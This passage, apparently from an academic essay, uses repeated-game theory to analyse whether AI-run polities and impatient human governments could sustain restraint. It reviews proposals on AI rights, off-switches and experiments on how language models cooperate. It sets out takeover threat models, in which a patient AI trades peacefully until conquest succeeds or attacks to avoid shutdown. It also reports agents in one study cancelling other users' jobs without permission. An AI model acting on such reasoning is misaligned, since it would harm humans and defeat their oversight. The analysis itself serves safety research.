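Lehrer and Pauzner's results cover two players who see each other's actions perfectly. Both discount factors approach 1 while the players' relative patience stays fixed, as happens when powers learn to respond faster. A government that discounts at 20% a year and a polity that discounts at 0.1% both approach a δ of 1, but the government still discounts each year 200 times as heavily. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the government with a δ of 0.4, which is impatient in absolute terms.

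Chen and Takahashi (2012), in *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting*, extended the result to any number of players. They require that no two players rank all streams of payoffs identically. This is easier to satisfy than full dimensionality, because two players who get the same payoffs in every period can still disagree about when they want them. A stream that pays 0 for ten periods and 1 in every later period is worth an average of 0.90 at δ = 0.99 but 0.11 at δ = 0.8. The group can therefore reward a patient punisher without rewarding an impatient offender. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of three players who always receive the same payoff, no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, cites a result showing that this lower bound disappears when the players differ in patience.

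Sugaya's theorem covers imperfect public monitoring and requires the same conditions as the version for equal discount factors. Signals must point to the likelier offender and show whether the others are carrying out a punishment, and full dimensionality must hold. It is still unknown whether unequal patience can replace full dimensionality when monitoring is imperfect.

### Who ends up with the resources

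In the sustainable trade above, the government's share falls from five-sixths of the total to 30% and stays there. Each trade of this kind moves later resources to the more patient side. Suppose a human government holds a claim to part of the solar system that falls due in 100 years. At an annual discount rate of 20%, the government values the claim at about two billionths of its face value, while a polity with a rate of 0.1% values it at 90%, so both would gain from a sale at almost any price in between.

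A deal that benefits both governments could still leave one side's descendants with very little. A ruler's high discount rate reflects the chance of losing office. It does not mean later citizens will need the resources less. A constitution or the treaty itself could forbid governments to sell such claims and allow only leases of a few years, though this would give up some gains from trade.

The descendants could also repudiate the deal, and this threat limits how much the polity can obtain. But how well it protects them depends on what they could still get after a breach. If the polity used its growing share to strengthen its position, the human side's minmax payoff would fall, and so would the smallest share the human side would accept.

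### When the partner looks only one period ahead

At the extreme, each human government might care only about its own term. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, analysed games between a player who stays for ever and a series of opponents who each play once. If both choose at the same time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the short-lived opponents always breach, so the long-lived player does too, however patient it is. Payments don't help, because a government with a δ of 0 would need 2 per period, leaving the polity with only the 1 it could get from mutual breach.

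Having the impatient government move first can solve the problem. If each government has to act first and the polity can respond within the same term, the government gets a payoff of 1 from a breach and 3 from restraint, so it chooses restraint. The polity reciprocates if its own δ is at least 0.5, because future governments would otherwise stop trusting it. An agreement with an impatient government should therefore put that government's steps first and let the polity respond quickly.

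### Reputations for firmness and for restraint

A patient power that faces a series of short-lived partners can also profit from their doubts about it. One deal from the bargaining contest pays the polity 4 and the government 2, the other pays the reverse, and no deal pays each side 1. In every period a new government either accepts 2 or demands 4, and the polity then gives in or refuses. The government demands 4 only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below two-thirds.

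In a single period the polity would give in, because it gets 2 by giving in and 1 by refusing. But suppose the governments think there is a 1% chance that its designers built it never to give in. Each time the polity refuses a demand, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by at least 1.5, because the government had thought the chance of a refusal was less than two-thirds. After 11 refusals the probability exceeds two-thirds, and no later government makes the demand. By always refusing, the polity guarantees itself an average payoff of at least 3.69 if its δ is 0.99. If its δ is 0.9, the guarantee is only 1.94, slightly less than the 2 it could get by always giving in.

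Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the general result in 1989. A sufficiently patient player facing short-lived opponents does almost as well as if it could publicly commit itself in advance, provided the opponents think there is some chance that it is already committed. The relevant commitment is the one that benefits the player most, which may well be a refusal to compromise.

A reputation for restraint can be harder to start than one for firmness, because a power can show firmness whenever somebody challenges it but can show that it rewards trust only after somebody has trusted it. Suppose each government moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and will keep restraint only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the polity will do the same. If the governments initially put that chance at 1%, the first one breaches and the polity breaches in reply. The next government learns nothing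 from this about how the polity would treat a partner that trusted it. To encourage trust, the polity could lodge a deposit of slightly more than 1 that a betrayed government may keep. A government would then risk nothing by trusting the polity, and an honest polity would lose almost nothing by lodging the deposit.

Doubts about stubbornness also change the war of attrition. Without them, in the equilibrium with the longest delays, the more patient side gives in faster. Each side gives in just often enough to make the other willing to wait, so a polity with a discount rate of 0.1% gives in at a rate of 10% a year, while a government with a discount rate of 20% gives in at 0.05% a year. If each side instead sees a 1% chance that the other will never yield, the government has to concede at the start about 99% of the time, because at its slow rate of giving in it would need some 9,000 years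 to convince the polity that it was stubborn, whereas the polity would need only 46 years to convince the government.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

The best-developed proposal for peace between humans and patient AI systems relies on repeated trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers AI systems that have somewhat different goals from humans and are strong enough to have some chance in a conflict. Its payoffs are those of the running game multiplied by 1,000, so each side gets 3,000 from peace and 1,000 from mutual attack, while a lone attacker receives 5,000. A human attack could mean shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack means permanently disempowering humans. Since an attack ends the game, no later punishment can deter it.

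A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that the law let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 rounds each will have earned more from trade than it would have from an attack.

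They argue that a bare right not to be shut down would be much less reliable, because it takes from humans whatever it gives the AI. In their example, an AI that obeys needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to an attack. Humans need to keep more than 3,000, since otherwise they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it could then attack them. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but no division of 3,999 would work.

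The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting. Endless trade at 3 per round is worth only 3/(1−δ), so if δ is below 0.9994, no number of rounds is enough, whereas Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only raise the number. With one trade a day, each side earns about 1,095 a year. That income, continued indefinitely, is worth about 5,500 to a government with an effective discount rate of 20%, 4,400 to one with a rate of 25%, and more than a million to a polity with a rate of 0.1%. The human side would therefore be the first to prefer an attack. An AI that expected this would also attack, because being attacked while at peace would leave it with nothing.

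Salib and Goldstein point out that even when trade is worth more to both sides than attacking, the result is a Stag Hunt, so mutual doubt could still lead to an attack. They would grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit the AI, because giving up that advantage would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

Treating the spoils as a fixed sum of 5,000 also makes patience look safer than it is. Conquered resources can keep producing as long as trade would. If they brought an AI more than 3 a day forever, it would prefer conquest at every discount factor, as with any decisive breach. Peace then depends on whether living humans are worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

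Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain worth trading with for a long time, even after AI outperforms them at everything. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which never has enough computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. But if energy were the scarce resource, feeding and housing people would use up energy the AI needed, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then do better to seize the energy and let humans starve. Trade also fails to protect humans from an AI that is certain to win a conflict with little loss.

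A patient AI might trade peacefully until it reached that point. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, waiting 100 years lowers the value of a later conquest by only about 10%, so waiting would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, even without counting the profits from trade in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make an eventual conflict worse in this way. They would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons, and would have humans build up their own defences. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack less worthwhile. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights would not outlaw such a switch, because existing law balances conflicting rights and would allow it with due process.

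*Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a similar contract with AI systems, considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might keep the contract only while it was useful. It answers in part that AI systems would also need the contract for protection against each other. This is plausible only if there are several AI systems with different goals.

Rival powers would have no court to enforce their trades. In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib says that reputation works best as a substitute for contracts in small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that complex economies among strangers need law. A handful of great powers is such a group. They could trade in small, frequent instalments, so that a power that cheated on one would gain less than it lost in future trade.

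Such trade could also replace the payments to an impatient government. If trade under the agreement is worth 1 per period to each side and stops once a breach is discovered, a government with a δ of 0.4 has just enough reason to remain restrained, as it does with a payment of 1 made in advance. The polity gets 4 per period instead of 2, because it profits from the trade too. But this works only if the government can't find another trading partner as good, since otherwise it would lose nothing when the polity stopped trading with it.

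## How people, algorithms and language models play repeated dilemmas

Theory doesn't predict whether players who could sustain restraint will do so. Economists have studied this in the laboratory since the 1970s. In the usual design, two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma for small sums of money. After each round, the game continues with a fixed, known probability, which acts as δ.

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed these experiments in 2018. People cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue and when mutual cooperation pays more. But they often cooperate little even when δ is above the critical value, and the main explanation is that they don't know what the other player will do.

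### How sure a player has to be

Suppose A thinks that B will follow grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always breach. If A follows grim trigger, it averages 3 against a B that does the same. Against a B that always breaches, it gets 0 once and 1 afterwards, an average of δ. If A always breaches, it averages 5 − 4δ against grim trigger and 1 against constant breach. Grim trigger is at least as good for A when

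3p + δ(1−p) ≥ (5−4δ)p + (1−p),

which simplifies to

p ≥ (1−δ)/(3δ−1).

At the critical discount factor, δ = 0.5, A has to be certain that B will play grim trigger for it to be worth playing too. At δ = 0.6 A needs to be 50% sure, and at δ = 0.9 only about 6% sure. Economists call this uncertainty about B strategic risk, and they call grim trigger risk-dominant when 50% confidence or less is enough.

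Strategic risk also depends on what happens to a power that shows restraint when the other does not, which doesn't affect the critical discount factor. If that power gets −10 instead of 0, perhaps because it loses some of its security, the critical discount factor is still 0.5. But A needs to be 92% sure of B at δ = 0.6, 41% sure at δ = 0.9, and only 5% sure at δ = 0.99. Very patient powers can risk restraint because the loss from one bad period is small compared with the gain from a long future of mutual restraint.

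People's choices follow this measure closely. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compare experiments from several laboratories that used nearly the same payoffs. A lone breach paid 50 and left the victim with 12, mutual breach paid 25 each, and mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48. The table compares the cooperation rates for the two lower values of δ with the confidence that the same reasoning requires.

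| δ | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Critical δ | Confidence needed | People's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | no level is enough | 8% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | at least 68% |

In the second and third rows δ is above the critical value, yet people cooperated only about a fifth of the time.

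### An opponent whose strategy is known

Strategic risk disappears if a player knows what the other will do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger, and used a quiz to check that they understood this. The best policy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below. Each participant played 24 games, with six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7.

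The next table shows how often people cooperated at the start of a game. Duffy and colleagues calculated the first two rows from the estimates in the 2018 survey.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Against another person, no experience | 46% | 56% |
| Against another person, after 25 games | 16% | 63% |
| 100 students against the computer | 10% | 76% |
| 149 online workers against the computer | 26% | 74% |

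Knowing the opponent's strategy made the students respond more strongly to δ, but about a quarter of them still defected at δ = 0.7. At δ = 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated, though defecting would have been better for them. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice in every round of every game. Another group of students, who played longer games with δ as high as 0.85, did hardly any better.

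More than half of the students and online workers cooperated at least once after they had defected, although the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. Many also made the mistake of trying to guess when the game would end. They cooperated for a few rounds and then defected in what they hoped was the last one, even though the chance of ending was the same in every round. This became more common with practice, rising among students from 10% of games in the first half of the experiment to 14% in the second. Leaders who felt that a long peace was bound to end soon might make the same mistake.

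Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer errors of the first kind and earned more. Personally more patient participants were more likely to start by cooperating, but only if they had scored low on that test. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find the problem hard fall back on habits from everyday life. An AI-run polity that could reliably do the calculation would have an advantage over most of these people, regardless of its own patience.

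### Algorithms with a programmed δ

A programmer sets a Q-learning algorithm's δ exactly, whereas human subjects come to the laboratory with their own level of impatience. For each possible outcome of the last round, the algorithm estimates the long-run payoffs from cooperating and from defecting. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time goes on. It then uses the payoff it receives to update that action's estimate.

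Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of these algorithms on the payoffs above, using three values of the reward for cooperation and four values of δ from 0.5 to 0.95. Training stopped once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. They then recorded the next 1,000 rounds, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each of the twelve combinations of reward and δ. For comparison, they used earlier experiments with people and ran new ones with 240 participants.

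With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve treatments, and significantly more in eight. The widest gap was at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40, where people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. Across all settings, raising δ by 0.1 raised the algorithms' cooperation by almost ten percentage points. Extending their memory from one round to two raised it by only about one point on average, and adding a third round did not raise it further.

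More experimentation during training helped only where cooperation was already attractive. When the algorithms made many more random choices, they cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. With a reward of 32 and the same δ, 92% learned to always defect, even though cooperation was an equilibrium and a 10% chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner would have justified trying it. To cooperate, an AI programmed to be patient must therefore also discover in training that restraint benefits it.

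People mostly used grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, but the algorithms often learned an odd strategy of cooperating only after a round in which both had defected. A pair using it alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and any opponent could easily exploit it. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rematched the algorithms within groups of ten, that strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative one, but cooperation stayed below 10% in most treatments.

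These algorithms are very simple and start with no knowledge of the game. Kasberger and colleagues leave open whether other designs might cooperate more.

### Language models and the chance of another round

Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of writing about cooperation, including the literature on this game. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered several of them in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model's prompt included an instruction to maximise its total score and the probability that the match would end after each round. The table converts this probability into δ.

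| Model | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly in line with the theory and almost stopped cooperating when δ fell below the critical value. GPT-4o mini cooperated more and soon died out, because successful strategies multiplied from one phase of the tournament to the next. In a tournament with Claude 3 Haiku, where most opponents were language models, all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time at δ = 0.9. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the cooperation rates depend partly on the mix of opponents.

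In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided that dependence by asking each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the last round. They used the same payoffs but called the options L and R. When the chance of stopping rose from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 generally became less cooperative, though each in different situations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change.

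Claude's strategy was to cooperate unless the other player had just exploited it. An opponent that always breaches then alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1. Because the 5 comes first, this is worth slightly more than a steady 3 at any δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, for example, the totals are about 31 and 30. The strategy did very well in tournaments against the other four models' strategies, but a rival looking for weaknesses would quickly find this one.

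The models also did not reason backwards from a known end. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated throughout and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Theory predicts defection in every round. This cooperation would be good news for a moratorium with a fixed expiry date if it lasted. But GPT-5 was the newest of the five, and defecting in the final round was the better choice whatever the other player did.

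GPT-4 played very differently in an earlier study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). In games known to last ten rounds, it never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. People similarly become more forgiving when they know that moves can go wrong by accident. GPT-4 did not respond to the probability that the game would continue.

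Several studies also find that the prospect of future rounds has little effect on how models play. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. A Phi model cooperated more when partners changed. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation, found that neither the chance of another round nor the number of past rounds that models could see affected cooperation in repeated games. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages and did not know when the game would end cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15.

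Evidence on longer memories is mixed. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that seeing more of the history tends to reduce cooperation, though the effect varies a great deal between models and games. But two Llama models that answered without first reasoning cooperated almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether they saw none of the history or the last 80 rounds.

### One sentence in the prompt

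The prompt's wording often had a larger effect than δ. When Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" added to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost every time. When they added "Be a saint" instead, four of the five models always cooperated.

Yet Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their score, and the models often cooperated. Their models could explain their reasoning before choosing, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. The two experiments also used different models, so it is unclear which difference matters. Neither experiment shows that a particular company's AI is cooperative by nature.

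An AI-run polity's willingness to cooperate, like its time preference, may be easy to change, so a treaty partner would want to know who controls the AI's instructions as well as how the polity behaves now.

### People playing with machines

People may also treat a machine differently from another person. Duffy and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which James Andreoni and John Miller told people that their opponent might be a computer playing tit-for-tat. Even though the games had a known last round, people cooperated more when they were more likely to face the computer. This fits the theory that a little doubt about the other side can stop restraint from unravelling. A polity with a visibly fixed commitment to reciprocity might likewise lead its neighbours to cooperate more.

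Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4 without telling them whether their opponent was human. In one version, GPT-4 predicted the person's next move before choosing its own. This slightly increased mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not change people's scores. Predicting first helped more in a game where the two players wanted to choose the same option but preferred different ones, and it raised people's scores there. Participants were also more likely to think this version was human.

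Cooperation between people and machines can harm others, though. Kasberger and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Tobias Werner, which found that pricing algorithms can collude more than people do in a simulated market. Powers that learned to cooperate with each other might likewise harm a weaker one.

### When separate agents get in each other's way

Powers can also fail to coordinate when none of them is tempted to breach. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group of users with a team that had one agent per user. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in four settings where users had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Group outcomes were generally worse with separate agents, even when the agents could message each other.

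In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their budget allowed. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could communicate and 7% if they could not. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, several times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did.

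Communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, because the agents could already read shared notes about patients. In another task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the final order was almost always sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 46% succeeded, compared with 73% when a rule blocked orders until the agent had read its messages.

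The experiment is relevant mainly to how powers would carry out an agreement they had already made. It does not test self-enforcing restraint, because the agents faced no repeated dilemma and could not punish each other over time. Adding a lead agent often helped, but independent powers have no leader. In a task where programmers' agents shared a queue for software changes, an agreed order of priority worked about as well without a leader. A treaty could set such an order and require each power to acknowledge objections before launching anything. The powers would still have to bargain over whose projects came first.

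### From points to power

The stakes in all these games were tiny. In the experiment with the grim-trigger computer, a single defection gained a participant at most 45 cents. Language models had nothing to gain, because their points were only numbers in a prompt. Telling a model that a game will continue with 90% probability shows how it reasons about future rounds, but does not give it a real stake in them. These results are therefore a poor guide to the effective discount rate of an AI that governs and has lasting goals.

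The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and language models' training data contains many descriptions of the game and of tit-for-tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers less useful, and the models' written explanations often discussed both. But a model that cooperates in a textbook dilemma might not recognise the same dilemma in a dispute over whether a mining probe counts as a claim, which would not come with a payoff table.

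No player in these games could destroy another, either. GPT-4o mini died out in one tournament, but its prompt did not include survival as a goal, and each match went on under the same rules whatever the players did. The experiments by Tingley and by McBride and Skaperdas come closer to a decisive breach, but their participants were people playing for small sums.

The reasoning about strategic risk carries over more easily, since it depends only on payoffs, δ and beliefs. In the game of restraint and breach, a polity with a δ of 0.99 should be willing to try restraint if it believes there is even a 0.5% chance that its rival will follow grim trigger. The Q-learning experiments suggest that an AI may not act on such odds if it learned to defect in training. Developers could check for this by testing a system in long simulated rivalries, with unfamiliar payoffs and opponents, before giving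 it any power over a real rivalry.
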